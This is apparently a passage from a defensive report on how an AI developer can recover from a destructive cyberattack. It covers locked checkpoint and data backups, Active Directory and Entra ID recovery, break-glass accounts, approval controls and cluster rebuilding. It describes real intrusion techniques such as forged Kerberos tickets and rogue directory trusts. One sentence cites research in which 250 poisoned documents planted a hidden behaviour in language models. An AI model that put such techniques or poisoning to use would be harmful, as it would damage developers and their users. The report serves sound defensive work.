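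The deletions went on for 43 hours. A legitimate program carried them out, so, as with the wipe commands at Stryker, there was nothing obvious to trigger security software.

Kyoto University then suspended its backups while it worked on preventing a repeat. Its *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* (2022) announced that backups would restart on 31 January, more than six weeks after the loss, and advised users to consider keeping important files on another system as well. An AI developer could not safely leave a training run without new backups for that long, so it needs a second way to make protected copies without relying on the software that failed.

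### Do market incentives already protect availability?

In *AI Integrity*, a report about secret modifications to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that availability is already "well-addressed" by market incentives. They define availability as keeping the infrastructure for developing and running AI working with little downtime. Companies lose revenue and customers when outages occur, so they have good reason to prevent them. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that integrity needs more attention because the market does less to protect it.

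The history of checkpointing supports them, at least for accidents. DeepSeek and ByteDance built elaborate systems to save minutes of training, and storage companies compete publicly over how many seconds a checkpoint takes. Large clusters break down so often that engineers can see the benefit of this work within days.

The same systems are weaker evidence that companies prepare for deliberate destruction. TierCheck sorts failures into crashes, broken machines and broken racks, and has no category for damage by an intruder. An and colleagues use the term "disaster recovery" for a system that limits the damage from hardware failures, but all of that system's storage is on the same network as the accelerators.

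Still, self-interest should be reason enough for a developer that has considered the risk to keep protected copies. If an attack at a random moment in the example run destroyed every checkpoint, it would waste $240 million of training on average. With a one per cent chance of such an attack, the expected loss would be $2.4 million, over 30 times the storage cost of daily copies.

Whether developers act on it is harder to judge, since they may keep protected copies without disclosing them. Banerjee and Aarne's claim is convincing for everyday outages but unproven for destructive attacks. Their example of a threat to availability is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a data centre with traffic but usually leaves stored data intact.

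### Which checkpoints to protect

The developer needs protected copies of only some of the checkpoints that it saves for fault tolerance. It needs recent ones to continue the current run, and a few older ones that it might want to return to.

The most valuable older checkpoints mark the end of a training stage. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and then use smaller sets of examples and feedback to shape its behaviour in post-training. Suppose the example developer finishes pre-training on day 80, and an attack on day 95 leaves it with only a checkpoint from day 94. It can still finish the model. But if it then discovers that it made a serious mistake in the first week of post-training, it would have to repeat all 80 days of pre-training to get back to where it was before the mistake, at a cost of $384 million.

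Developers return to such checkpoints often. Wan and colleagues reported that over six months, ByteDance's engineers adapted checkpoints to a different arrangement of machines 13,080 times to move between training stages, but only 1,870 times to resume pre-training. They did so another 19,844 times for evaluations. The developer should therefore keep a protected copy from the end of each stage for as long as it might build new models from it, and renew the copy's lock before it expires.

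Some older checkpoints from the middle of a stage are also worth keeping because the loss, a measure of the model's errors, sometimes rises suddenly during training. Maurya and colleagues describe going back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the run as the most practical remedy. A developer that keeps 60 daily copies to protect against attackers will have many earlier checkpoints to choose from.

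#### When weights are enough

The developer can back up the weights alone for models that it only wants to run or evaluate, including those that customers already use and those it has retired. Weights are also enough to begin a new stage of training if the developer plans to reset the optimizer. FlashNext-RL's system saves separate files for running the model (about 225 gigabytes of weights) and for resuming training (923 gigabytes).

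For the example model, the weights take up two terabytes, a seventh of the full checkpoint. But Maurya and colleagues warn that the optimizer state is essential to restarting a run successfully, so leaving it out of the current run's backups isn't worth the few hundred dollars saved per copy.

#### What makes a checkpoint usable

A checkpoint consists of many files. In ByteDance's system, each accelerator's process writes separate files for its share of the weights, its share of the optimizer state and other settings. If the example developer did the same, each checkpoint would have about 300,000 files. One small metadata file records how they fit together. Without this file, the developer would be in much the same position as Maersk when it lost the index to its backups.

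The backup software must also avoid copying a checkpoint that the cluster is still writing. TierCheck adds a marker to remote storage only after every machine has finished writing its part of the checkpoint. During recovery, it ignores any checkpoint without a marker. The backup software could wait for the same marker before making a protected copy.

To continue smoothly, the run also needs its step number, its learning-rate schedule and its place in the training data. ByteDance's checkpoints contain all of these, but they store the location of the datasets rather than the data itself. If an attacker has wiped the datasets, staff can use the checkpoint to identify exactly which documents should come next, but they can't recover the text from it.

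The checkpoint format also matters, because a developer may have fewer working machines after an attack. ByteCheckpoint and Olmo-core save checkpoints that can be loaded onto a different number of accelerators. Before ByteDance had this feature, its engineers ran separate conversion jobs, which took about half an hour on average when they resumed training. A developer should not have to write such conversion software during a recovery.

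### Training data

Backing up text takes little time or money. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At four bytes per token, they would fill about 59 terabytes, roughly as much as three large checkpoints. The example developer could copy that dataset in 80 minutes at 100 gigabits a second and store it for about $1,200 a month. Since text that the run has already used doesn't change, the developer could copy it once and add new material as it arrived.

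Raw web pages, images and video can take up far more space, so the developer has to decide which of them it could collect again.

| Material | Could the developer get it again? | What to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Mostly, though some will have changed or vanished | The cleaned text, plus raw copies of rare sources |
| Open datasets and software | Usually | The exact versions in use |
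| Licensed data | Only if the supplier still has it and the contract allows | The data, where the licence permits, and the contract |
| Human feedback | No, only new feedback | Every rating, with the question and instructions |
| Filtering decisions | Only by repeating the work | The list of accepted documents and the filtering code |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Slowly, by rebuilding them | Tasks, scoring programs and complete software images |
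| Tokenizer | Perhaps from a released model | A copy with every checkpoint |

The tokenizer, the table that turns text into tokens and back, deserves special care because it is small enough for staff to overlook. A model's weights are nearly useless without the matching tokenizer, since the model would receive the wrong number for each word.

Human feedback is expensive to replace and impossible to recreate exactly. The original raters may have left, and people may judge the same answers differently a year later. Much of the feedback is also about answers from an older model, and the developer would need a copy of that model to generate similar answers for new raters. All of this material is text and numbers, so a protected copy would cost very little.

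Developers can easily forget to back up their filtering decisions because these exist only as the difference between the raw data and the final dataset. A developer might spend months removing duplicates, spam and low-quality pages and choosing how much of each source to include. It can preserve the results by keeping a list that records each document's source, date, licence and digital fingerprint, and why the document was accepted or rejected. For ten billion documents at 200 bytes each, the list would take up two terabytes.

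Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of where training data came from, mainly to help catch tampering. The same records would help after a wipe, and if the developer had to collect its web data again, they would also show which documents were new and needed careful screening. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

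Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. Each contains the task, the software the model may use and a program that scores its work. Saving a complete image of an environment takes more space than saving a list of its software, but it is a more reliable backup. With only a list, engineers may find that an old version of some component is no longer available when they try to rebuild the environment.

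#### The G-Drive fire (2025)

South Korea's government lost a large store of work files in a fire because it had decided not to back them up, reportedly due to their size. The fire began on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room. It stopped all 709 government systems at the site, according to a South Korean government report, the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

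The destroyed systems included G-Drive, where officials kept their work files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* put the loss at 858 terabytes and reported that G-Drive had no backup, allegedly because its capacity was too large. Government Technology reported that the loss affected 125,000 users, while *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) put the number at about 750,000 officials. The larger number may include everyone entitled to use the service.

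Size was a poor reason to go without a backup. At the prices in the checkpoint example, storing 858 terabytes would cost about $17,000 a month, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy the data in 19 hours. The developer in that example would store more data than this in locked checkpoints alone. The government's prices may have been higher and its network slower, but probably not by enough to make a backup impractical.

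All but one of the 96 systems that the fire destroyed had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. But The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that none of the 96 had disaster recovery for its servers, and questioned official claims about daily backups. Both reports can be true, because an organisation can back up its data without having spare machines ready to use it.

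By 14 November, staff had restored 693 systems in Daejeon. They rebuilt the rest at a site in Daegu and finished on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The fire was an accident at a public body, so it reveals little about the incentives or recovery speed of an AI company. But it shows that an organisation can leave its largest dataset unprotected because of its size.

### Code and experiment records

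Engineers usually keep code in a version-control system such as Git, which records every change. Their laptops normally hold the full history of the projects they work on, but an attack may reach the laptops too. The AI developer should send changes every hour to a protected backup that keeps old versions even if someone deletes or rewrites the history on the main server.

The code alone may not be enough to start training. Engineers also need the exact versions of outside software, the finished programs that the cluster runs, the settings for its machines and the scripts that launch the job. They may keep some of these outside version control. A new version of just one component could also make the training software fail or run slowly. It is safest to save a complete, working set of the code and these other components with each protected checkpoint. Engineers can then restart the run with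 the software that produced the checkpoint before they try anything newer.

Immutable backups of code can also preserve mistakes. If an engineer accidentally saves a password in the code, nobody can remove it from the backup, so the developer should change the password, as it would after any leak.

Experiment records describe which ideas the developer tried, with what settings and results. They are small relative to their value. Suppose the example developer used a million accelerator-days on smaller experiments before its main run. Repeating them all would cost $48 million, whereas the settings, measurements and researchers' notes might fill only a few terabytes. The developer wouldn't need to repeat every experiment, but without the records it might not know which ones to skip.

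Records of failed experiments are especially easy to lose, because the final model contains little trace of them. Some of the reasoning behind researchers' decisions may exist only in chat messages and shared documents, which are stored on the office systems that a wiper is most likely to hit. The developer should back up these messages and documents or ask researchers to briefly summarize each important decision in the experiment log.

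### Legal duties to delete

A locked backup can prevent a company from deleting data when a law or contract requires it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in some circumstances require a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. Licences may require a customer to delete data when a contract ends. Regulators can also order companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models that it had developed with its users' photos.

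A 60-day lock can therefore outlast the time the developer has to act. But Britain's data-protection regulator accepts that erased data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it, as long as nobody uses the data in the meantime. Regulators elsewhere may be stricter, so a developer needs legal advice before choosing the length of its locks.

Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. Suppose the example developer locks a copy of its human feedback on day 40. On day 45, a rater asks it to erase their personal data, and staff delete the data from the main dataset. If an attacker wipes that dataset on day 60, restoring the day-40 copy will bring the rater's data back. Staff can prevent this by keeping a list of deleted records and removing those records again before anyone uses the restored dataset. The list should contain record numbers rather than names, and its own protected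 copy must be newer than the backup of the data.

The developer can also encrypt each person's records, or each supplier's data, with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the data. The locked file remains, but nobody can read that part of it. These keys need the same safeguards as the backup keys, except that any delay on destroying one must be short enough to meet the one-month deadline.

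The developer can also reduce the conflict by locking less personal data. It could remove names and contact details from human feedback before making the protected copy, and keep customer conversations in a separate backup with a shorter lock. Public text is harder to treat this way because personal details are scattered throughout it.

Checkpoints are harder to deal with, because deleting a document from the training data does not remove its influence on weights already trained on it. Whether those weights count as personal data under EU law depends on the case, including how easily someone could extract personal details from the model. If a regulator ordered the developer to delete a model, the developer could not erase copies under a compliance lock until the lock expired. It could destroy the private key that decrypts them, but if all its backups depended on that key, it would lose its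 backups of every other model too. A developer that expects such orders should use a separate private key for each model, even though its key holders would then have more shares to look after.

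## Restoring control of accounts and administration

After an attack, staff can restore a server from a perfect backup and lose it again the next day if the attacker still has an administrator account. If the example developer gets its training job running after ten days but misses one account that the attacker created, the attacker can repeat the wipe and cause a second outage. The developer therefore has to establish who its administrators are, and lock out everyone else, before it restores anything those administrators control.

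Changing passwords is not enough to restore control of accounts. In the Storm-0501 attack that Microsoft investigated, the group already controlled part of the victim's Active Directory and had passwords for several cloud administrators, but multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a hardware key, kept the group out of those cloud accounts. The group then found an account that was not assigned to a person, held the highest cloud role (Global Administrator) and had no second factor. It reset the account's password in Active Directory, and a synchronisation server copied the new password to Entra ID. Entra ID required a second factor to be set up at the next login, so the group registered its own.

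Storm-0501 then registered its own directory as a trusted one in the victim's Entra ID. This let the group log in as almost any employee without the employee's password, so a company-wide password reset would not have stopped these logins.

### How Active Directory spreads damage

Active Directory is a database of accounts, machines and permissions. A company divides it into one or more domains, and a set of domains that trust one another forms a forest. Each domain normally runs on several domain controllers. An administrator can make a change on any writeable controller, which sends the change to the others. Each change has a version number, and when two controllers hold conflicting values, they normally keep the one with the later version.

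Like other kinds of replication, this spreads an attacker's changes. If an intruder deletes all the cluster engineers' accounts on one controller, the deletion soon reaches every office. Restoring one controller from yesterday's backup doesn't help while damaged controllers are still connected to it, because the deletion is newer than the restored accounts and replication removes them again.

Attackers can also use replication to steal password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords that an attacker can try to crack or sometimes use directly. Storm-0501 did this by imitating a domain controller and requesting the hashes from a real one. After such a theft, staff have to assume that the attacker can log in as anyone.

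A usable backup contains the domain controller's operating system, the directory database (a file called Ntds.dit) and SYSVOL, a shared folder of login scripts and security policies. *Appendix A* of an older edition of Microsoft's recovery guide has one procedure for backing up the full server and another for backing up only its "system state", a smaller set of files that includes the directory. The full backup is more useful after a wipe because staff can restore it to different hardware.

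Directory backups go out of date. Active Directory keeps a record of each deleted account for a limited time, usually 180 days, so that the deletion reaches every domain controller. Restoring a backup older than that could bring back deleted accounts, because no controller still has a record of their deletion. The backup also contains everyone's password hashes, so the developer should encrypt it as carefully as a model checkpoint.

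Staff need some secrets that they can't get from a directory that is down. One is the local password for starting a controller in repair mode. Another is the recovery key for any disk encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* advises having these keys to hand, but many companies store them in Active Directory, which creates another circular dependency.

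### Recovering a forest

Forest recovery means rebuilding every domain from backups. It discards all changes made since those backups, and Microsoft says that in many cases it should be the last option. Semperis' *What to Watch for When Using the Microsoft Active Directory Forest Recovery* counts 149 pages of instructions and cross-references. Semperis sells software to automate the job, so it benefits from making the manual process look hard, but the order of the steps below does leave plenty of room for mistakes.

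#### Isolate and restore

Staff disconnect all the existing controllers and prepare a network that has no link to them. *Manual Runbook Steps for Active Directory Forest Recovery*, from Commvault, another company that sells recovery software, warns that restored controllers might pick up the corruption again if they can communicate with the original directory.

Staff then restore one writeable controller in each domain, as Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* explains. They begin with the root domain, which holds the groups with power over the whole forest, and always restore a parent domain before its children. On the first controller, they mark its copy of SYSVOL as the master for later controllers. They check the restored data before continuing and start again with a different backup if they find damage.

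#### Remove the other controllers

The restored controller still lists all the others as partners, although they are now wiped or untrusted. Staff delete those entries and the matching network addresses. They also assign the restored controller the few jobs that only one controller may do at a time, such as allocating the numbers that identify new accounts.

If a restored controller reissues those numbers, new accounts can inherit access meant for someone else. Suppose the newest usable backup is from the evening of day 59, and on the morning of day 60 a new employee receives account number 5,001 and access to a folder of model weights. Restoring the backup erases the account, but the folder's permissions still list number 5,001. The next person to join could receive that number and, with it, access to the weights. Microsoft therefore recommends skipping ahead by 100,000 numbers. Staff also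 have to cancel the block of numbers that the controller had reserved before the backup.

#### Change the secrets

If staff suspect an attack, they should reset the passwords of all administrative accounts before adding more domain controllers. They should also replace group managed service accounts, which programs use and whose passwords Active Directory generates automatically. An intruder who has copied the data used to generate those passwords can calculate them.

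The most important secret is the password of krbtgt, an account that no person uses. When someone logs in, Active Directory issues a ticket that lets them request access to other services. It encrypts the ticket with a key derived from krbtgt's password, according to Microsoft's *The KRBTGT Account*. An attacker with that key can forge a ticket, called a golden ticket, for any user, and resetting that user's password doesn't prevent this.

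Staff have to reset krbtgt's password twice because Active Directory keeps the two most recent ones. Microsoft requires them to wait at least ten hours, the default maximum lifetime of a ticket, between the resets. Forged tickets may keep working until the second reset, so it is safer to leave the restored controllers isolated until then. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* warns that a reset invalidates the tickets of applications that depend on Active Directory, so staff may have to restart some of those applications.

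#### Reconnect and rebuild

Staff connect the restored controllers on the isolated network and test replication between them before connecting them to the production network. At least one controller must hold the global catalog, an index of the whole forest that users need in order to log in. Staff then back up each restored controller and create the remaining ones by installing fresh copies of Windows and letting the directory replicate to them.

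Several mistakes have recognisable symptoms, which Microsoft describes in its guide.

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Old controllers are still listed | The controller can't allocate new account numbers and logs event 16650; event 16648 follows once staff have cleaned the list |
| More than one controller has a "master" SYSVOL | Conflicting copies of policies and scripts |
| One domain's index comes from a newer backup than another domain's data | Email to some users fails, and vanished accounts appear in the address book |
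| Staff did not skip ahead in the account numbers | Nothing at first; a new user may later have access intended for someone else |
| Staff cancelled the reserved numbers correctly | The first attempt to create an account fails and the next succeeds |
| The global catalog is incomplete | Users have trouble logging in, and event 1119 has not appeared |

Unexpected access to files is the hardest of these to notice, since it produces no error and the new user may not report it.

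The ten-hour wait takes up much of the 24-hour target for the identity system. The developer could still meet the target by doing other work during the wait. In the schedule below, only the length of the wait comes from Microsoft; the other durations are guesses.

| Hours after the attack | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Disconnect controllers; collect backups, keys and instructions |
| 3–7 | Restore one controller per domain and check it |
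| 7 | Reset administrators' passwords; reset krbtgt for the first time |
| 7–17 | Remove old controllers, repair network names and account numbers, inspect the cloud directory |
| 17 | Reset krbtgt again |
| 17–21 | Test replication and make new backups |
| 21–24 | Connect to the production network and let recovery staff log in |

If the first backup is infected, restoring another adds four hours and the developer misses its target. A company with a single domain can skip the steps that keep several domains consistent.

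### What a cloud directory can restore

A younger AI developer may have no Active Directory and manage its accounts entirely in a cloud service such as Microsoft's Entra ID. Microsoft runs Entra ID's servers, so customers don't have to rebuild domain controllers, but they do have to repair their own accounts and policies.

Microsoft only recently added a built-in backup to Entra ID, its identity service. *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a preview, released in March 2026, that kept five daily copies. The backup was generally available by August, according to *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery is now generally available* (Robichaux, 2026). The standard plan now keeps up to seven days of copies. Microsoft's December update (2026) lists a premium plan, still in preview, that keeps up to 30 days.

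According to Microsoft, no user or application can turn off, change or delete these backups, even with the highest privileges, which protects them from an attacker who has captured an administrator account. To use a backup, an administrator creates a report of the differences between it and the present directory, reviews the report, and restores everything or selected objects.

Seven days is short compared with the time an intruder may spend inside a network. If someone entered the example developer's network on day 40 and attacked on day 60, the standard copies would go back only to about day 53 and could all include the intruder's changes. The premium plan would go back to about day 30, but only if the developer had turned it on early enough, because the history grows by one copy a day. The plan costs $0.025 per object per month, according to KBY Technologies' *Entra Backup and Recovery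 Premium Preview*. For 50,000 objects that is $1,250 a month, about the same as running the training cluster for 22 seconds.

Neither plan can undo everything.

| What the attacker did | How staff can repair it |
|---|---|
| Weakened a login policy | Restore it from the backup |
| Deleted a cloud account | Recover it within 30 days, unless someone deletes it permanently first |
| Deleted an account permanently | Create a new one and rebuild its access |
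| Changed an account copied from Active Directory | Repair it in Active Directory |
| Changed a group's owner or automatic membership rule | Correct it by hand or with another tool |
| Made Entra ID trust an outside directory | Find and remove the trust by hand |

The last row matters because of Storm-0501. Microsoft's and KBY Technologies' lists of what the service restores don't mention trusted outside directories, so staff should look for them separately.

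Permanent deletion is the most damaging of these. A recreated account can have its old name, but it gets a new identifier, and permissions granted to the old identifier may not apply. If an attacker permanently deleted the account the training job uses, engineers might have to rebuild its access to every dataset.

In November 2026 Microsoft introduced a partial remedy called Hard Deletion Protection, also in preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* that it blocks permanent deletion for seven days after an ordinary deletion. Once it is on for an object, nobody can switch it off. An attacker can still perform an ordinary deletion of a protected account and interrupt whatever depends on it, but staff have a week to restore it. Administrators can protect only 20 objects of one type at a time, so protecting 1,000 accounts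 would take at least 50 operations. The developer should start with administrator accounts and those that run training and backups.

By August 2025, Microsoft had also restricted the permissions of the accounts that copy data from Active Directory to Entra ID, which closed part of the route that Storm-0501 had used.

Other cloud directories differ in what they let administrators restore. Google has long let them restore a deleted Workspace user within 20 days. On AWS, they can't restore a deleted role, a type of identity that programs often use. A new role with the same name has a different internal identifier, so permissions elsewhere that pointed to the old role don't work for it. A developer that uses these services should therefore keep its own protected record of accounts, roles and permissions, preferably as files that software can use to recreate them.

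Restoring the directory does not restore the office systems that rely on it. *Restore a Microsoft 365 Tenant After a Catastrophic Attack* (Redmond, 2026) says that restoring a single Microsoft 365 service is straightforward but restoring all of a company's services is not. Redmond, who writes guides for Microsoft 365 administrators, noted that recovery products usually ignore configuration data. A company could therefore recover its email but not the rules that control who can share files with outsiders.

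### Preparing a separate place to work

The isolated recovery environment should have its own small directory that does not trust the main one, and laptops that the company's device manager cannot wipe.

The recovery effort also needs its own chat and telephone service. Storm-0501 sent its ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account, so a company that discusses its recovery on its usual chat service may reveal its plans to the attacker. Staff should set up the replacement in advance and keep a printed list of contacts. Otherwise they will have no reliable way to check that someone who joins the new chat is a colleague.

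Microsoft notes in its guide that virtual machines are convenient for restoring the first domain controllers because staff can attach them to a new virtual network without changing their addresses. For the identity system alone, the developer might need four servers and 20 laptops. If these cost $100,000, that would equal the cost of half an hour of training cluster time.

The people who run backups should also have separate accounts. A server that backs up domain controllers can read the whole company's password hashes, and someone who controls it could plant an altered directory in the backups. The separation is incomplete in Entra ID because a Global Administrator automatically has the powers of a backup administrator. An intruder with the Global Administrator role could not delete Entra ID's backups but might restore one to undo repairs staff had just made.

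### Emergency accounts

A break-glass account is an administrator account that staff use only when normal logins fail. A company may need one even if its directory is undamaged, because Entra ID can refuse logins from devices that Intune, the device manager, has marked as insecure. An attacker who controls Intune could mark all the healthy laptops as insecure and lock everyone out, according to Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane*. Administrators then couldn't log in to Intune to correct the setting.

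Companies therefore exempt break-glass accounts from some login rules, which makes those accounts attractive to attackers. Microsoft (2026) recommends reducing or eliminating exemptions in its advice on securing Intune, while its new AI agent for identity security recommends login policies that exempt break-glass accounts. A company can follow both recommendations by exempting only these few accounts and securing them in another way.

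The example developer could create two cloud-only accounts, each with its own hardware security key, and keep the keys in safes at different sites. Neither account should depend on Active Directory, a company phone or an enrolled laptop. Staff must register the keys when they create the accounts, because Storm-0501 got in through a powerful account that had no registered second factor. Any login to either account should set off an alarm on a system outside the main directory.

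A hardware key can't be split among several people the way an encryption key can, but one person could hold the key and another its PIN. The developer then needs a substitute for each of them, since nobody can use an emergency account if the only person who knows the PIN can't be reached.

### Controls on mass commands

A week after the Stryker attack, CISA urged US organisations to secure their device-management systems. Its alert, to which Stryker and Microsoft contributed, made three main recommendations: give each administrator only the permissions the job requires, use multifactor authentication that resists phishing, and require a second administrator to approve sensitive changes. Phishing-resistant methods, such as hardware keys, work only with the genuine login page, so attackers can't use a fake login page to trick an employee into giving them a code.

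Besides wipe commands, the approval rule should cover scripts, applications, configuration and administrators' own permissions, which CISA also listed. If a company required approval only for wipe commands, an attacker could send every laptop a script that erased its disk, or give a second captured account the right to approve wipes.

When Intune requires multiple administrative approval, one administrator requests an action and gives a reason, and nothing happens until another approves it. Microsoft applies the rule to commands sent by software as well as those sent from its web console. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) gave instructions for the control a year before the Stryker attack. Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, recommended in its *Best Practices* (17 March 2026) requiring approval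 by default for all destructive Intune commands.

Intune did not alert approvers to waiting requests, according to System Center Dudes, a blog for administrators. Approvers who have to keep checking a page may respond slowly or start approving requests without reading them. Microsoft recommends deciding in advance who covers approvals during an incident, documenting an emergency route, and reviewing every change afterwards. The emergency route should not let one person wipe thousands of machines, because an attacker could use it too.

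Microsoft advises restricting each administrator to a defined group of devices, which limits the damage when approval fails. If the example developer divided its 5,000 laptops into ten groups of 500, an attacker who captured two administrators of one group could wipe only the laptops in that group. Global administrators could still reach every laptop, so the developer should have very few of them and grant their powers only for a limited time.

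Petri argued that CISA's measures are essential but incomplete, because Intune now helps determine who can log in, so companies should protect it as strictly as the directory. That seems right, and an AI developer should protect its cluster scheduler and the tools that reinstall servers just as strictly. A command to reinstall all 12,500 servers would do more harm than one to wipe every laptop. The developer could require two approvals for any command that affects more than, say, 100 servers at once, and let automatic repairs continue below that limit.

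The guidance is almost entirely about preventing misuse. CISA's alert has no advice on regaining control of a device manager after an attacker has taken it over.

### Credentials for training jobs and AI agents

Resetting employees' passwords doesn't affect service principals and other accounts used by programs. According to Microsoft, the group Storm-2949 took over employees' accounts, then tried to add its own credentials to a service principal so that it could return without using those accounts. It failed only because it lacked the necessary permissions. Weizman and Mudi reported that Storm-3168 used compromised service principals to obtain more credentials and delete cloud resources.

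A training job needs an account to read its data and save checkpoints. It is simplest to put the same long-lived key on all 12,500 servers, but then an intruder on any one of them can copy the key and use it elsewhere until someone changes it. A safer design gives each server a token that expires after an hour. Stolen tokens then expire on their own, so after an attack staff mainly have to secure the service that issues tokens.

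A failure of the cluster's token service can stop the training run, because the servers can't renew their tokens and within an hour the job may be unable to read data or save its work. The developer should therefore run this service separately from the office directory, with its own administrators and backup. Training could then continue while staff repaired the office systems, provided they were confident that the intruder had not reached the cluster.

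AI agents complicate the clean-up because they often hold credentials for many systems. An agent that fixes bugs may be able to change code, start cluster jobs and read internal documents. Microsoft (2026) updated its documentation in August 2026 to state that Entra ID's backups cover agents' user accounts, their identities and the blueprints used to create them. But restoring an agent's entry in Entra ID does not replace a password that the agent holds for a code repository elsewhere, so an attacker who stole that password could still use it.

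Restoring a program's account can also restore an attacker's access. KBY Technologies reported that Entra ID's recovery brings back the permissions granted to a service principal, the account a program uses. That would include any permissions an intruder had added before the backup. Staff should compare each account's permissions with a list of those it needs, which requires a current inventory with a named owner for every program and agent.

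If staff issue new secrets while the intruder still has administrator rights, the intruder can read those too. So the developer should first secure the directory, then the store that holds its secrets, and only then create new credentials from a clean machine. It should suspend all agents in the meantime. If it needs some for repairs, it can give them new accounts that expire within hours and cannot change permissions. An agent should not count as the second approver for a mass command, because an attacker who controls the system that runs agents could supply both approvals.

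### Links between cloud providers

A developer may train models on one company's cloud, serve customers from another and store backups with a third. It can make the other clouds trust logins from its main directory, an arrangement called federation, so that staff don't need separate passwords for each. Federation also removes many long-lived keys, but someone who controls the main directory may be able to reach all three clouds.

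Storm-0501 similarly moved between parts of one company. The company's subsidiaries had separate directories and cloud accounts, but links between the directories let the group move from one to another until it found the poorly protected administrator account.

The example developer should therefore list all its federation links and be able to cut each one without using the main directory, which requires a break-glass account at every provider. During an attack, staff should cut the links before repairing the directory, because an intruder could otherwise delete resources in the other clouds during the repair. Cutting a link may stop a training job from reading data held elsewhere, so managers should decide beforehand who is allowed to cut links.

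Once the directory is clean, staff replace the keys it uses to sign logins, remove any trust relationships they can't explain, and restore the links one at a time. The separate backup account should have no link to the directory, so its few administrators need their own hardware keys to log in.

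## Rebuilding a wiped compute cluster

Once the example developer's administrators have clean accounts again, they still have 12,500 servers that won't start. Reinstalling the software is the easier part, because the servers are nearly identical and can load the same files at the same time. Faults in the network between them take longer to find, and a server with damaged internal software may need a visit from a technician.

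Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how a small team at the AI company turned 511 bare servers, each with eight accelerators, into a cluster that trained a 70-billion-parameter model. Rebuilding a wiped cluster would follow much the same order, but some of the problems the team had with its new cluster, such as miswired cables, should not recur in one that was working the day before an attack.

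### From the management network to a running server

Large clusters usually have a separate management network. It connects to a baseboard management controller in each server, a small computer that keeps running when the rest of the machine is off. Through this controller, an engineer in another building can switch the server on, change its settings and see its screen. Without the management network, Imbue's staff would have had to set up every machine with a USB drive, keyboard and monitor.

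The developer should therefore restore this network first and keep it disconnected from everything else. Engineers then log in to the controllers from clean laptops, change the passwords and reinstall the controllers' own software, in case an intruder still has access to them.

The next layer is firmware, the software stored on chips inside the server that starts the machine before any operating system loads. Accelerators, network cards and disks also have their own firmware. Engineers compare each version with an approved list and replace any that doesn't match. Large companies have many components to check; Meta, for example, updates more than 50 different components in its training clusters, and low-level updates often take hours to install or require a restart (Meta, 2024).

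Imbue installed an operating system by hand on only one server, which then supplied the rest. Each of the others requested a system over the network when it started. The first server identified it by its hardware address and sent a small temporary system, which installed the permanent one. Discovering the addresses automatically proved unreliable, so Imbue collected them beforehand. Some servers also had clocks so wrong that the servers rejected valid security certificates and could not install any software.

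In other clusters, servers load the operating system from the network every time they start and install nothing on disk. Omnia's *Re-provision Cluster Nodes*, a guide to one set of installation tools, warns that rebuilding a scheduler control server can require rebuilding every server in its cluster. The developer should therefore finish the control servers before it starts on the other 12,500 servers.

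Copying the system takes little time if the developer has prepared for it. If the system image is 20 gigabytes, 12,500 servers need 250 terabytes. A shared connection of 10 gigabits a second, like the one between Imbue's cluster and the outside, would take 56 hours to deliver that. Twenty installation servers inside the cluster, each sending 100 gigabits a second, would together take 17 minutes.

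Restarting the machines takes longer. *Rev Up Compute Node Reboots* (Walker and Selwood, 2025) describes how engineers cut the time for a supercomputer server to restart and become available for work from 35.5 minutes to 10.4. Most of the saving came from putting software and settings into the image instead of applying them after each start. The developer would probably restart its servers in batches, since Imbue found that restarting many at once could overwhelm the software that manages the network. In batches of 500, restarting the whole cluster would take about 15 hours at 35.5 minutes per batch, or a little over four hours at 10.4 minutes per batch.

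### The fabric and storage

Engineers call the fast network between accelerators the fabric. Imbue's fabric connected 4,088 accelerators with 320 switches and about 10,000 links. At the same ratio, the example developer would have nearly 8,000 switches and 245,000 links, though designs vary widely. DeepSeek connected 10,000 accelerators with 122 switches. An and colleagues calculated that a more conventional design would have needed 1,320.

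After a wipe, engineers restore the switches' settings and the software that manages the network fabric, then compare the links the software detects with the wiring plan. Imbue's management software at first detected none of the switches because a design error had divided the top level of the fabric into eight separate networks. Wiper malware can't move cables, but a developer that lost its wiring plan would struggle to distinguish broken links from links that had never existed.

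Many network faults appear only under load, so Imbue wrote a test that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports exceeded 97% of their theoretical capacity, some switches crashed, and staff disabled or repaired the ports that failed. This testing matters because a fabric can route around only a few bad links. Automatic rerouting stopped working reliably once about 10% of Imbue's fabric had problems.

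Extra staff shorten this stage only up to a point. Fifty technicians can clean fifty connectors at once, but only one test of the whole fabric can run at a time, and fixing one fault may reveal another. New faults would also appear, since links break in normal use. At DeepSeek, link failures made up 30% of hardware faults, excluding errors in the direct connections between accelerators.

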